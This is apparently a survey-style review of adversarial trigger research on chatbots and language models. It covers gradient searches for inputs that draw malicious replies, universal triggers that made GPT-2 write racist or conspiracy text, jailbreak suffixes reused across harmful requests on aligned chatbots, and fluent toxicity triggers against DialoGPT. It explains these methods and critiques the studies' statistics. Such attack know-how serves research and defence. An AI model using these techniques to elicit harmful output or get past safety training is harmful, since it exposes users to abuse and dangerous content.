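He and Glass defined three kinds of success. A greedy hit means that greedy decoding produces the target word for word. An average hit means that the target's average log-probability per token is above a threshold T. T is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to real replies in its test data, which is −3.95 for the Ubuntu model without attention. A minimum hit means that the log-probability of every token in the target is above T.

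The minimum hit is needed because a reply can have a high average log-probability even if one of its words is very improbable. Suppose a reply has five tokens with log-probabilities of −1, −1, −1, −12 and −1. The average is −3.2, which is enough for an average hit. But the fourth token, which might be the insult itself, has a probability of only 6 in a million, so the reply would not be a minimum hit.

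He and Glass also reported average and minimum hits for plausible inputs only. An input counted as plausible if its language model score was above the average for real messages, which was −4.12 for Ubuntu. They didn't define a plausible greedy hit, because they found very few greedy hits even without this restriction.

The table gives the share of the malicious list that gibbs-enum hit. In cells with two figures, the first is for any input and the second is for plausible inputs.

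| Training data | Attention | Greedy hits | Average hits | Minimum hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu | No | 0% | 53.9%, 48.6% | 13.6%, 9.1% |
| Ubuntu | Yes | 0% | 57.7%, 49.2% | 16.7%, 10.2% |
| Switchboard | No | 0% | 18.9%, 18.7% | 0%, 0% |
| Switchboard | Yes | 0% | 20.8%, 19.6% | 0.1%, 0% |
| OpenSubtitles | No | 3% | 72.9%, 59.4% | 29.4%, 8.8% |
| OpenSubtitles | Yes | 6.6% | 73.5%, 60.8% | 29.4%, 9.8% |

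The random list had no hits of any kind. The paper's text slightly overstates the results in its table. It gives the rate of average hits with plausible inputs as "larger than 20%" for all three collections, but the Switchboard figures are 18.7% and 19.6%. It also gives the rate of plausible minimum hits as more than 10% on Ubuntu and OpenSubtitles, but only one of the four models for those two collections exceeds 10%.

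Only the few greedy hits, where greedy decoding produces the target sentence, show a chatbot reliably giving a malicious reply. They all come from models trained on film subtitles, which are full of such sentences, and their trigger inputs are jumbles of words and punctuation that nobody would type by accident. He and Glass also found many plausible inputs, but reported none that always produces the malicious reply.

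Some inputs are barely plausible. Several of the Switchboard triggers begin with the same pronoun five or six times in a row. The language model scores these triggers well because transcripts of telephone speech contain many such stumbles.

Switchboard may have had fewer hits because its models depend less on the input. Using the previous sentence lowers perplexity only from 42.0 to 40.3 on Switchboard, but from 61.7 to 52.1 on Ubuntu. He and Glass suggest that a model whose replies depend more on the input is easier to manipulate through it.

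They also tested greedy decoding on a toy problem small enough to try every input. The model reads a word of up to six characters, from a set of 33, and spells out the word likely to come next. No input made it produce any of 500 malicious strings exactly. However, the test may not have covered every input. There are about 1.3 billion six-character inputs, but the paper gives 2.5 million non-word outputs as 19.81% of the total, which implies fewer than 13 million inputs.

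### As likely as a proper reply

A log-probability of −3.95 corresponds to a probability of about 1.9% per token. A four-word threat has five tokens, counting the one that ends the reply, so it can qualify as a hit with a total probability of

(e^−3.95)⁵ = e^−19.75 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁹

or 2.6 in a billion. At that rate, a user would have to enter the trigger about 380 million times, on average, to receive the threat once. This is the lowest probability that qualifies, and individual hits may be much more probable.

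He and Glass describe a hit as the model assigning a malicious reply more probability than a proper one. This is correct when the comparison is with a single typical reply of the same length. But any message has a great many proper replies, so the chatbot will give one of them almost every time, even if each has a tiny probability. A hit therefore means that a malicious sentence is as likely as a single proper reply, which may still be very unlikely.

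There are also many malicious sentences, and the chance that an input produces any one of them is the sum of their probabilities. The hit rates don't measure this total, because the search looked for a separate trigger for each target. For some inputs, the total could be far higher than 2.6 in a billion.

He and Glass also tested a looser threshold that let each token be half as probable. The average hit rate with plausible inputs rose from about 49% to 73% on Ubuntu and from about 19% to 40% on Switchboard. They found this alarming because 2^L times as many samples would be enough to get a malicious reply of L tokens instead of a proper one, which is only 32 times as many for five tokens. But 32 times 380 million is about 12 billion, so both kinds of reply can be extremely rare even when the gap between them is small.

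### What training leaves out

He and Glass attribute this to ordinary training, which they say gives a model examples of what to say but not of what to avoid. Their example is a death threat from an Ubuntu model. People on the Ubuntu help channel often discuss killing processes and sometimes joke that someone's mother might kill them for wiping her computer. A model that generalises well from these sentences will assign some probability to a plain threat, because it hasn't been trained to restrict such sentences to joking contexts.

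More than 70% of the Ubuntu targets with plausible minimum hits never appeared in the training data, even as part of a longer sentence, so the models hadn't simply memorised them. Some triggers were on the same topic as the reply. For instance, asking how to change a password made the chatbot more likely to ask for the user's password.

Generalisation stops at the random list, whose scrambled words remained improbable whatever the input. He and Glass attribute this to the decoder working much like a language model, but they didn't test that explanation in this study. Their follow-up, *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (2019), proposes teaching a model what to avoid.

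### Learning to write triggers without access to the model

Gibbs-enum needs white-box access, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) attacked a chatbot as a black box in *Say What I Want*. Their target was a public sequence-to-sequence model that its developers had trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges.

Liu and colleagues built a reverse model that takes a target reply and generates a message that might produce it. They sent 160,000 tweets to the chatbot, recorded its replies, and trained the reverse model to predict each tweet from the reply. They then improved the model with reinforcement learning. It generates a message, the chatbot replies, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the average word embeddings of that reply and the target reply. Any reward below 0.5 counts as zero.

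A follow-up, *Chat as Expected* (Liu, Derr and colleagues, 2020), trained a new input generator for every target reply. The 2019 paper had rejected this design as unrealistic for an attacker because it needs so many exchanges with the chatbot. With the published settings, the generator sends up to 250 messages per round for up to 50 rounds, or at most 12,500 messages for one reply, compared with at most 200 for the reverse model once it is trained.

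In both studies, the targets were whole replies, either sentences the chatbot had produced before or real tweets. The table shows the average similarity between the target tweet and the chatbot's actual reply, by tweet length in words.

| Message sent to the chatbot | 1–3 words | 4–6 words | 7–10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message the tweet really answered | 0.439 | 0.518 | 0.566 |
| Reverse model, one attempt | 0.486 | 0.560 | 0.588 |
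| Reverse model, best of 50 | 0.599 | 0.678 | 0.709 |
| Reverse model, best of 200 | 0.621 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| New generator for each target (2020) | 0.690 | 0.726 | 0.748 |

Most of the reverse model's advantage comes from having many attempts. With one attempt, it beats the real message by only 0.02 to 0.05. A fairer comparison would also take the best of 200 ordinary messages.

At a threshold of 0.5, the reverse model succeeded for roughly 80% to 100% of targets, and the 2020 generators for 85% to 100%. That threshold is very lenient, because messages that people had really sent averaged between 0.44 and 0.57 without any attack. At 0.8, the 2020 generators succeeded for about 80% of the chatbot's own earlier replies of four words or more, but for only 34.5% of those with one to three words.

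Averaging embeddings also ignores word order and can miss a contradiction. One target in the 2019 study was "i'm just trying to be a good person". The chatbot's reply scored 0.952 even though it said that it wasn't, and that it was just trying to be a better person. Longer replies score higher even without an attack, probably because averages over more words tend to resemble each other.

The 2020 study also had a target-word task, in which the reply only had to contain a chosen word. The reward was the target word's probability minus that of the most probable other word, taken at the point in the reply where this difference was largest. The generators succeeded for 65% of 200 common words but only 30% of 50 swear words and insults, even though Liu and colleagues allowed twice as many rounds and twice as many sampled messages per round for the second group.

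This reward depends on the chatbot's word probabilities, so the attack needs access to more than the replies an ordinary customer sees. An attack can also count as successful without producing an abusive reply. In one example, the chatbot swore while declining some food, which is rude but not an attack on the user. He and Glass had targeted whole sentences because a word such as "kill" can be harmless in context.

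In their 2019 paper, Liu and colleagues conceded that their work was "not a model attack task in the true sense", because the inputs did not have to stay close to an original message, and noted that the same was true of He and Glass's work. By that definition, no trigger input is an attack. A more serious doubt is whether eliciting a harmless reply counts as an attack. When a 2020 generator asked the chatbot what was going on and it answered "nothing much", the chatbot was behaving normally. Only the malicious words in these two studies tested whether a chatbot would say something it shouldn't.

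### Existence and likelihood in aligned chatbots

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a prompt of limited length can make a given transformer, the kind of network behind current chatbots, produce a chosen answer. This holds even for a single answer and greedy decoding. Checking a proposed prompt is easy, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The proof uses special transformers that encode logic puzzles, so it concerns the worst case. Triggers for real chatbots may be much easier to find, as most of those for the normal list were.

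Many harmless sentences now have an obvious trigger, which is a request to repeat the sentence. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write fluent prompts that make Llama 3.1 produce an exact sentence. In some runs, the model mostly learned to ask Llama to repeat the sentence. Asking whether a trigger exists is more useful for replies that a chatbot has learned to refuse.

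In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) directly measured how likely those replies are. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any trigger or jailbreak, to five aligned chatbots and compared one greedy reply to each request with 10,000 sampled replies. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

| Chatbot | One greedy reply | 10,000 samples |
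|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With only one reply per request, four of these chatbots would look almost equally safe. The larger test separates them, but it is sensitive to mistakes by the judge, a language model fine-tuned to score harmfulness. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, those errors alone would mark about 63% of requests as having drawn a harmful reply. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge's error rate is well below one in 10,000, at least for Olmo's refusals.

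Drawing 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues also estimated the probabilities by importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of the chatbot by shifting its internal activations away from refusal, sampled k replies from it, and computed

(1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)

Here c is the request, h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the probabilities of the reply under the original and unsafe versions of the model. If half the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less probable under the original, the estimate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It estimates the total probability of all harmful replies to one input, whereas each of He and Glass's hits concerns a single reply.

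Small probabilities matter more for a chatbot with millions of users. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour too rare for developers to see in testing will occur regularly after release. Angell and colleagues calculate that a harmful reply with a probability of one in a million would appear about once a day if a chatbot received a million such requests daily. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ as too small to measure by plain sampling. That range includes the 2.6 in a billion probability of a five-token hit.

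That figure applies only when someone enters the trigger. A particular jumble of 15 words is unlikely to appear even once in a billion ordinary messages, but many people may make the same harmful request in plain words. Angell and colleagues found that rephrasing even a plain request, with no intention of attacking the chatbot, could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

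## One trigger for many inputs

Most of the attacks described so far need a new search for every message or every target reply. With a universal trigger, the attacker searches once and attaches the same token sequence to many inputs. The best-known universal trigger for text generation made GPT-2 produce racist text, but the experiment tested a narrower claim than the word "universal" suggests.

### From image noise to inserted words

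The idea comes from image classification. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that a single faint pattern of noise could make a classifier mislabel most natural images. In the notation of *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), slightly simplified, the attacker looks for a vector v such that

k(x + v) ≠ k(x) for most images x, with ‖v‖ ≤ ε

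Here k(x) is the label the classifier gives to image x, and ε limits the strength of the noise. Commonly, each colour value can change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that noise with 4% of the images' magnitude fooled leading classifiers on about 80% of images or more. Around 2,000 training images were enough to find noise that fooled a classifier on at least half of images.

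In *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2019), Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied the idea to text by inserting the same few words into every input. Readers can see the inserted words, so the attacker limits their number rather than their visibility.

To find the trigger words, Behjati and colleagues moved each word's embedding a step along the gradient, then replaced it with the nearest real word by cosine similarity. They did this after every update, so the next one started from real words. He and Glass had converted their continuous vectors into words only at the end of the search, which ruined the attack.

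The main test used news articles in four equally common categories. A recurrent classifier labelled 93.4% of them correctly. Inserting one word at the start of every article reduced this to 49.7%, two words to 30.1%, and three to 25.4%. A classifier that gives every article the same label scores 25%, and this one now labelled almost everything as science and technology. The inserted words were mostly technical terms that rarely appear in other kinds of news, so the attack worked partly by adding real evidence for the wrong category.

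The single-word result depends on the network. A variant that processes the text in both directions still scored 89.1% after one inserted word, and one that averages its internal states over the whole text scored 87.9%. Both fell below 30% after three inserted words.

### The universal objective

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, developed a stronger search and applied it to text generation as well as classification. Suppose an attacker wants a model f to give the output ỹ. To attack one input x, the attacker looks for a trigger t that minimises

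L(ỹ, f(t; x))

where L is the loss and t; x means the trigger followed by the input. For a universal trigger, the attacker minimises the expected loss over a whole distribution D of inputs:

E_{x∼D} [ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

The search estimates this expectation by averaging over batches of examples. Suppose trigger A has a loss of 0.1 on one input and 5 on another, while trigger B has a loss of 1 on both. A is better for attacking the first input alone, but B is better under the universal objective because its average loss is 1, compared with 2.55 for A.

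The definition for images requires success on most inputs, which a low average loss doesn't guarantee. A trigger can work so well on some inputs that its average loss is low even though it fails on many others. Researchers therefore need to count successes on inputs that the search didn't use, as Wallace and colleagues did for their classifiers.

### How the search chooses a token

The search starts from filler, such as the word "the" repeated three times, and attaches it to every example in a batch. The program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding of each trigger token, then averages the gradients over the batch. It uses the average to estimate what would happen if it replaced the current embedding e with the embedding e′ of another token:

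estimated change in loss = (e′ − e) · ∇ₑL

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. HotFlip uses the same kind of linear estimate to choose letters.

Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to show a step. Suppose the current embedding is (0, 0) and the batch has two inputs, with gradients (3, −2) and (−1, −2). Their average is (1, −2). The table gives the estimated change for three candidate tokens.

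| Candidate | First input | Second input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −5 | −1 | −3 |
| (2, 0) | 6 | −2 | 2 |

An attack on the second input alone would start with (1, 1). The universal search tries (−1, 1) first because it has the lowest average, then runs the model on the batch with that token in place and measures the real loss. This check matters because the linear estimate is accurate only for small movements. Swapping one token for another can be a large movement, so the loss might fall by much less than 3, or even rise.

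Each estimate needs only one dot product, so the program can score the whole vocabulary with little compute. Like gibbs-enum, it then shortlists the best candidates for a position and checks each one exactly, but on a batch of inputs rather than a single input.

Wallace and colleagues added a beam search, which keeps several versions of the trigger at once. For reading comprehension, the program kept five versions and tried 20 candidates for each at every position. It compared the resulting 100 sequences, kept the five with the lowest loss on the current batch, and moved one position to the right. Beam search greatly improved attacks on reading comprehension but made little or no difference for classifiers.

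When a model splits words into parts, replacing one part of the trigger may produce text that the tokenizer splits differently when someone types it in. After each replacement, the program therefore turned the trigger back into text and split it again. This rarely caused problems with triggers of three to six tokens. Searches from different random starts ended with similar losses, which suggests that a model has many effective triggers.

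### Triggers for classifiers and reading comprehension

Wallace and colleagues first attacked a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They banned words that express an opinion, since adding "amazing" to a bad review would be a trivial attack. Three words placed before every positive review cut accuracy on those reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and a different three words cut accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers reduced accuracy further, from 46% on positive reviews with one word to 13% with ten.

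Newer networks had the same weakness. In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) attacked DistilBERT, a small pretrained transformer. Five words reduced its accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%.

Wallace and colleagues' best-known classifier result concerns entailment, a task in which the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. On pairs where the second sentence does follow, adding one word to its start reduced accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. The 89.94% is an average for three models, and the 0.55% matches their average for the word "championship". The word "nobody" reduced average accuracy further, to about 0.2%.

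Some of these errors are debatable. If the first sentence describes a man playing a guitar and the second is "A person is making music", putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence makes it ungrammatical, but a person asked to label the pair might well choose "contradiction". Adding "championship" brings in something the first sentence doesn't mention, which is a reason to answer "neither". The models mostly gave those answers. A universal trigger, like a small change to a message, can change the correct output.

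The attack's success also depended on the correct label. For pairs that did contradict each other, the best trigger words lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. The most effective words were closely linked to quirks in the training data, which are discussed in the section on why universal triggers work.

In the reading-comprehension attack, the model answers a question by selecting words from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues chose a false answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and put it inside a trigger at the start of the paragraph. They counted an attack as successful only if the model selected exactly that answer. On the model used to search for the triggers, attacks succeeded on 44% to 48% of "who", "when" and "where" questions and 32% of "why" questions. When they inserted the false answer without the surrounding trigger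 words, the success rates were 14% to 29% for "who", "when" and "where" questions and 0.6% for "why" questions.

The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure of 72% for "why" questions. Wallace and colleagues got that result on another model, after using that model's answers to decide which tokens to remove from the trigger. The attack can therefore carry over to a different model, but this result required querying that model.

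### What the GPT-2 experiment tested

GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives. A universal trigger can't force it to write one exact sentence after every input, because a good language model will continue each input grammatically. Wallace and colleagues therefore aimed for text similar in content to a set of racist statements. They placed the trigger t before a user's input x and minimised

E_{y,x} Σᵢ log(1 − p(yᵢ | t, x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁))

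where y is a racist statement and yᵢ is its i-th token. This differs from the usual negative log-probability. Raising a token's probability from 0.90 to 0.91 lowers this loss by about 0.105, but raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers it by only 0.010. With the negative log-probability, the same changes are worth 0.011 and 0.69. The search is therefore rewarded most for tokens that are already likely, whereas gibbs-enum concentrated on the unlikely ones. Neglecting unlikely tokens makes sense here, because no particular sentence has to appear in full.

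At first, Wallace and colleagues used racist tweets as the targets and non-racist tweets as the user inputs. They later found that thirty racist statements, written by hand and about ten words long on average, gave similar results even if they left the user inputs out. The search that they then adopted minimised

E_y Σᵢ log(1 − p(yᵢ | t, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁))

This formula contains no input x, so the search averaged only over the thirty targets and didn't look for a trigger that works with many inputs. A trigger found this way could still work with many inputs, but only testing it on them could show that.

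The search produced a trigger of six sub-word tokens for the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. Wallace and colleagues generated 100 samples, labelled them by hand, and reported that 98% were racial or offensive and 63% contained an explicitly racist statement.

According to an appendix to the paper, GPT-2 generated these samples from the trigger alone, drawing each token from the ten most probable. The 98% and 63% therefore measure how often the trigger works by itself, not whether it works across different user inputs. The paper's evidence that it does consists of two printed samples with different user inputs and an invitation to try others in an online demonstration.

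The appendix labels 63% of the samples racist, 20% racial but not racist, 25% offensive but not racist, and 2% neither. These categories are meant to be exclusive, but the percentages add up to 110%, so at least one is also wrong. If the whole error were in the first category, the rate of explicit racism would be 53%. The error could just as well be elsewhere, but the rate would be high either way.

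The trigger ends with the name of a racial group, which might have been enough on its own to produce the racist text. Wallace and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-2 only that name. Of 100 samples, 2% were explicitly racist, so the other tokens mattered. The trigger still worked when they replaced the name with that of another group.

The trigger may work less well when a user's text follows it. Subhash and colleagues tried its four words in all 24 orders. Only six orders produced coherent racist text, and five of those ended with the group's name. They then replaced the name with each of 100 random English words, and only five of the new versions produced problematic text. These were manual checks of a single trigger, but they suggest that the last word before the model starts writing matters a great deal, and that word would come from the user if the user's text followed the trigger.

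### Choosing a topic and a stance

Heidenreich and Williams (2021), in *The Earth Is Flat and the Sun Is Not a Star*, asked whether the same search could make GPT-2 write about other subjects and control the text's stance. They chose four statements: vaccines are safe, humans are changing the climate, the Earth is flat, and the debunked PizzaGate conspiracy theory is true.

For each statement, they wrote three sets of target sentences, one supporting it, one opposing it and one mixing the two. They generated 50 triggers from each set and 20 samples from each trigger, for 12,000 samples in all. They labelled each sample as on or off topic, then labelled the stance of the on-topic ones. They published an example trigger only for the flat Earth, which they considered the least harmful subject.

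The table gives the share of on-topic samples, first averaged over the 50 triggers and then for the best one.

| Topic | Supporting targets | Mixed targets | Opposing targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine safety | 88%, 100% | 83%, 100% | 85%, 100% |
| Climate change | 85%, 100% | 86%, 100% | 73%, 100% |
| PizzaGate | 17%, 50% | 50%, 95% | 39%, 90% |
| Flat Earth | 17%, 75% | 19%, 70% | 6%, 55% |

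The averages are more reliable than the figures for the best triggers, which are too optimistic because Heidenreich and Williams chose each best trigger using the same 20 samples on which they reported its success. If all 50 vaccine triggers in the first column really had a success rate of 88%, each would have about an 8% chance of scoring 20 out of 20, so about four would get a perfect score by luck.

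These triggers were also tested without a control like the one Wallace and colleagues used. The published flat-Earth trigger contains "earth" and "theories", and GPT-2 would probably write about the Earth after many ordinary phrases with those words. Without results for such phrases, it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from the search.

Stance was harder to control than topic. Text about vaccines tended to oppose vaccination, and text about the climate tended to accept that humans are changing it. Target texts with the opposite stance weakened these tendencies but didn't reverse them on average. The trigger that was best at producing text accepting human-made climate change came from target texts that denied it.

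For PizzaGate and the flat Earth, the stance of the generated text did shift with the targets, but few samples were relevant. A trigger built from sentences supporting a flat Earth produced relevant text in only 17% of samples on average, or three or four out of 20. Heidenreich and Williams warned against drawing broad conclusions from so few. Subhash and colleagues later tried the published flat-Earth trigger and a new one built from anti-vaccination text, and both sometimes produced text that took the opposite stance.

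None of this tests whether one trigger works with many user inputs. Heidenreich and Williams used the version of the objective without x and gave GPT-2 only the trigger. They suggested sending a trigger to a social-media account suspected of being a bot. A person would be confused or ignore it, whereas a bot might start writing about the flat Earth. But a bot would usually read the trigger along with its developer's instructions and earlier posts, and the experiment included neither.

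### One suffix for many harmful requests

With an aligned chatbot, the attacker's own request decides the topic, and the trigger only has to prevent a refusal. The output that the attacker wants therefore changes with the input. If y(x) is the opening of a reply that agrees to request x, the universal objective becomes

E_{x∼D} [ −log p(y(x) | x; t) ]

with the trigger t now placed after the request as a suffix. An attacker can also skip the averaging, find a suffix for one request, and hope that it works on others.

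In *AnchorRep*, a paper that mainly proposes a defence, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) measured how often a suffix built for one request also works on others. They took 15 suffixes that GCG had built for single requests on five different models, attached each one to 29 other requests, and sent the results to Mistral-7B, an open model. Mistral-7B gave a harmful reply in 51.3% of cases. The most successful suffix worked on 27 of the 29 requests (93.1%).

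Other models gave very different results. The table compares these reused suffixes with GCG suffixes that Wertheizer and colleagues built for each request on the model under attack. The reuse figure for Mistral is higher than 51.3% because it comes from the paper's separate comparison of models.

| Model | Suffix built for the request and model | Suffix reused from another request |
|---|---|---|
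| Mistral-7B | 76% | 58% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 42% | 5.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 86% | under 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | under 1% |

Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that universality over requests results from insufficient safety training and isn't a basic property of transformers. The differences between models suggest that it isn't a basic property, but Vicuna casts doubt on the safety training explanation. It was the easiest of the four models to break with a suffix built for the purpose, yet reused suffixes almost never worked on it. Resistance to reused suffixes is therefore a poor guide to a model's overall safety. If most of the suffixes in this comparison came from other models, as in the main experiment, their low success rate on Vicuna may also be partly due to poor transfer between models.

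Another possible explanation for the Mistral result is that the model would have complied with some of the 29 requests even without a suffix. Wertheizer and colleagues don't report its compliance rate without suffixes, so the experiment gives an ASR but no ΔASR. If Mistral had complied with 30% of the plain requests, for example, the suffixes would have added only about 21 percentage points.

Several details suggest this could matter. In a smaller test with eight requests, suffixes from only ten steps of the search succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 36% after 500 steps. If almost all of the effect appears this early in the search, some of it may come from the requests themselves, or from adding any strange text at all. The type of request also made more difference than the type of suffix. Suffixes built for different kinds of harm had average success rates of 41% to 56%. Across all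 groups of suffixes, requests about chemical and biological weapons succeeded at most 48% of the time, while requests for misinformation succeeded 67% to 100% of the time.

Wertheizer and colleagues interpret the same pattern as evidence of a general signal that makes the model comply, which the search finds early and then weakens by fitting the suffix too closely to one request. They note that suffixes with a high final loss, which look like failed attacks, succeeded on 71.3% of other requests, compared with 46.3% for the rest. But the overall average was 51.3%, so only three of the 15 suffixes can have been in the high-loss group, which is too few to establish a rule, and one of them was the suffix that worked on 27 requests. Testing random suffixes of the same length, and no suffix at all, would help decide between the two explanations.

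### Universal over inputs, topics or positions

A trigger can be universal over inputs, if it works whatever else the user writes; over topics, if it works for different subjects or target outputs; or over positions, if it works wherever it appears. A trigger that is universal in one of these ways may not be universal in the others. The table shows what each experiment tested with a fixed trigger.

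| Experiment | Different inputs | Different topics or outputs | Different positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behjati and colleagues, news | Thousands of articles | No | Possibly |
| Wallace and colleagues, reading comprehension | Many questions of one type | Other false answers | Start and end of paragraph |
| Wallace and colleagues, GPT-2 | Two printed samples | Other racial groups | No |
| Heidenreich and Williams, GPT-2 | No | No, new triggers for each topic | No |
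| Wertheizer and colleagues, aligned chatbots | 29 requests | Several kinds of harm | No |

Heidenreich and Williams showed that the search method works for several topics, but not that one trigger can cover them all. Wallace and colleagues came closer to a shared trigger in reading comprehension. They replaced the false answer inside each trigger and left the other words alone, so that a trigger built for "new york" now contained "los angeles". The new answers succeeded for 41% to 49% of questions, about as often as the originals. The same surrounding words therefore worked with different false answers, though only for one type of question at a time.

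Wallace and colleagues tested the effect of position by moving finished triggers from the start of the paragraph to the end. The success rate rose from 31.6% to 37.4% for "why" questions but fell from 42.9% to 31.6% for "where" questions. It fell by more than half for "who" questions, from 34.4% to 13.5%, and for "when" questions, from 39.4% to 13.9%.

Behjati and colleagues also found that position made a large difference for one-word triggers. A word at the start of a news article reduced accuracy to 49.7%, but accuracy stayed at 88.7% with a word at the end and 92% with one in the middle. Position mattered much less for five-word triggers, which reduced accuracy to between 26% and 29% in all three places. However, the search takes position as one of its settings, so these results may compare different words as well as different positions.

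A trigger's position is more complicated in a conversation than in an article, because users can put the trigger only in their own messages, and each new turn moves it further from the model's next reply. None of these experiments tested whether a trigger still affects replies several turns later.

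## Triggers that read like ordinary conversation

Most of the universal triggers for GPT-2 were strings of unrelated words, which a reader would easily notice. Several research groups have since looked for triggers that pass for ordinary messages. They call these triggers "natural" or "imperceptible", but they define these words differently.

### Four parts of naturalness

To pass as ordinary conversation, a trigger must be fluent, relevant, coherent with earlier messages and inoffensive. Suppose an attacker has to write the next message in a conversation about growing tomatoes. "Tomato ripe how red many" is on topic but not fluent, and "The committee approved the new timetable" is fluent but irrelevant. "I've never seen a tomato" is fluent and relevant, but incoherent if the speaker has just described their own tomato plants. "Only an idiot would grow tomatoes" meets the first three requirements,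 but a moderator would immediately notice the insult.

Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, call an attack imperceptible if it is fluent, relevant and coherent, so the insult qualifies. Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022), in *Why So Toxic?*, mainly require that a classifier doesn't rate the message as toxic (rude or hateful), a requirement the timetable remark would meet.

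*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) examines attacks that edit an existing text. It separates validity, whether readers see the same relevant meaning as in the original, from naturalness, whether they think a person wrote the text. In its survey, 378 people judged more than 3,000 texts, including the output of nine attacks that change words. They recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer, so people may notice an altered text even if it passes an automatic check.

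### A fluency term in the universal objective

Mehrabi and colleagues started from Wallace and colleagues' universal adversarial trigger, or UAT. Their first modification, UAT-LM, adds the probability of the trigger itself under a language model. The search looks for a trigger t that maximises

Σ_y [ Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | t, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) + Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | t₁ … tⱼ₋₁) ]

where y runs over a set of toxic sentences. The first term is their version of the UAT objective. The second is the addition, and it resembles the one in He and Glass's search for plausible inputs. Neither term contains the conversation, so UAT-LM can make a trigger more fluent but not more relevant.

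Mehrabi and colleagues used six-token triggers and measured their perplexity with GPT-2. The average was about 10 million for UAT and 10,000 for UAT-LM. That is a large improvement, but guessing uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 50,000. On average, GPT-2 therefore gave each token in the UAT-LM triggers only about five times the probability that random guessing would.

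### Letting a chatbot write the attack

The second modification, unigram trigger with selection criteria (UTSC), uses the universal search to find a set of one-token triggers. The attacker gives these tokens and the conversation so far to a dialogue model, which generates ten candidate messages. Because the model's input includes the conversation, the messages tend to be relevant, and a single odd token does little harm to their fluency.

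Toxicity classifiers then score the candidates. UTSC-1 sends the most toxic one. UTSC-2 sends the least toxic of those above a threshold, or the most toxic one if none is above it. UTSC-3 sends the least toxic of all ten.

Mehrabi and colleagues tested the attacks in 100 conversations of ten turns each, using the small version of DialoGPT as both attacker and victim. Half the conversations started from a sentence on a neutral topic from Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations about encyclopedia topics, and half from a sentence on a more sensitive topic from Reddit. The attack came on the third turn. They classified the replies with Toxic-bert, the Safety classifier and Google's Perspective API, which scores text from 0 to 1 for toxicity.

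Crowd workers also judged 300 conversations with UAT, UAT-LM and UTSC-1 attacks, with three workers rating each conversation. They rated UTSC-1 highest for fluency, relevance and coherence, and UAT very poorly on each. All three attacks drew a toxic reply in roughly 20% of conversations. With 100 conversations per attack, that figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the test couldn't have detected modest differences between the attacks.

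The workers didn't rate any conversations without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the 20% the attacks caused. DialoGPT is sometimes toxic without provocation. Ren, Li and colleagues tested it on Twitter conversations in *Malevolence Attacks Against Pretrained Dialogue Models* (2025) and got abusive or otherwise malevolent replies to about 9% of unaltered messages. The conversations in Mehrabi and colleagues' study were on different topics, and the background rate there may have been lower.

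UTSC-1 messages had a perplexity of about 160, compared with 39 for DialoGPT's conversations without an attack. This comparison may make UTSC-1 look less natural than it is, because DialoGPT is closely related to GPT-2, which makes its text easy for GPT-2 to predict. The original messages in Ren and colleagues' data had a perplexity of about 340, though the language model and the topics may have been different.

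### Fluent but insulting

The most effective UTSC attack overall also used the rudest messages. The table gives average Perspective scores for the attacker's message and the victim's reply.

| Variant | Message sent | Toxicity of message | Toxicity of reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTSC-1 | Most toxic candidate | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| UTSC-2 | Least toxic candidate above the threshold | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| UTSC-3 | Least toxic candidate | 0.10 | 0.11 |

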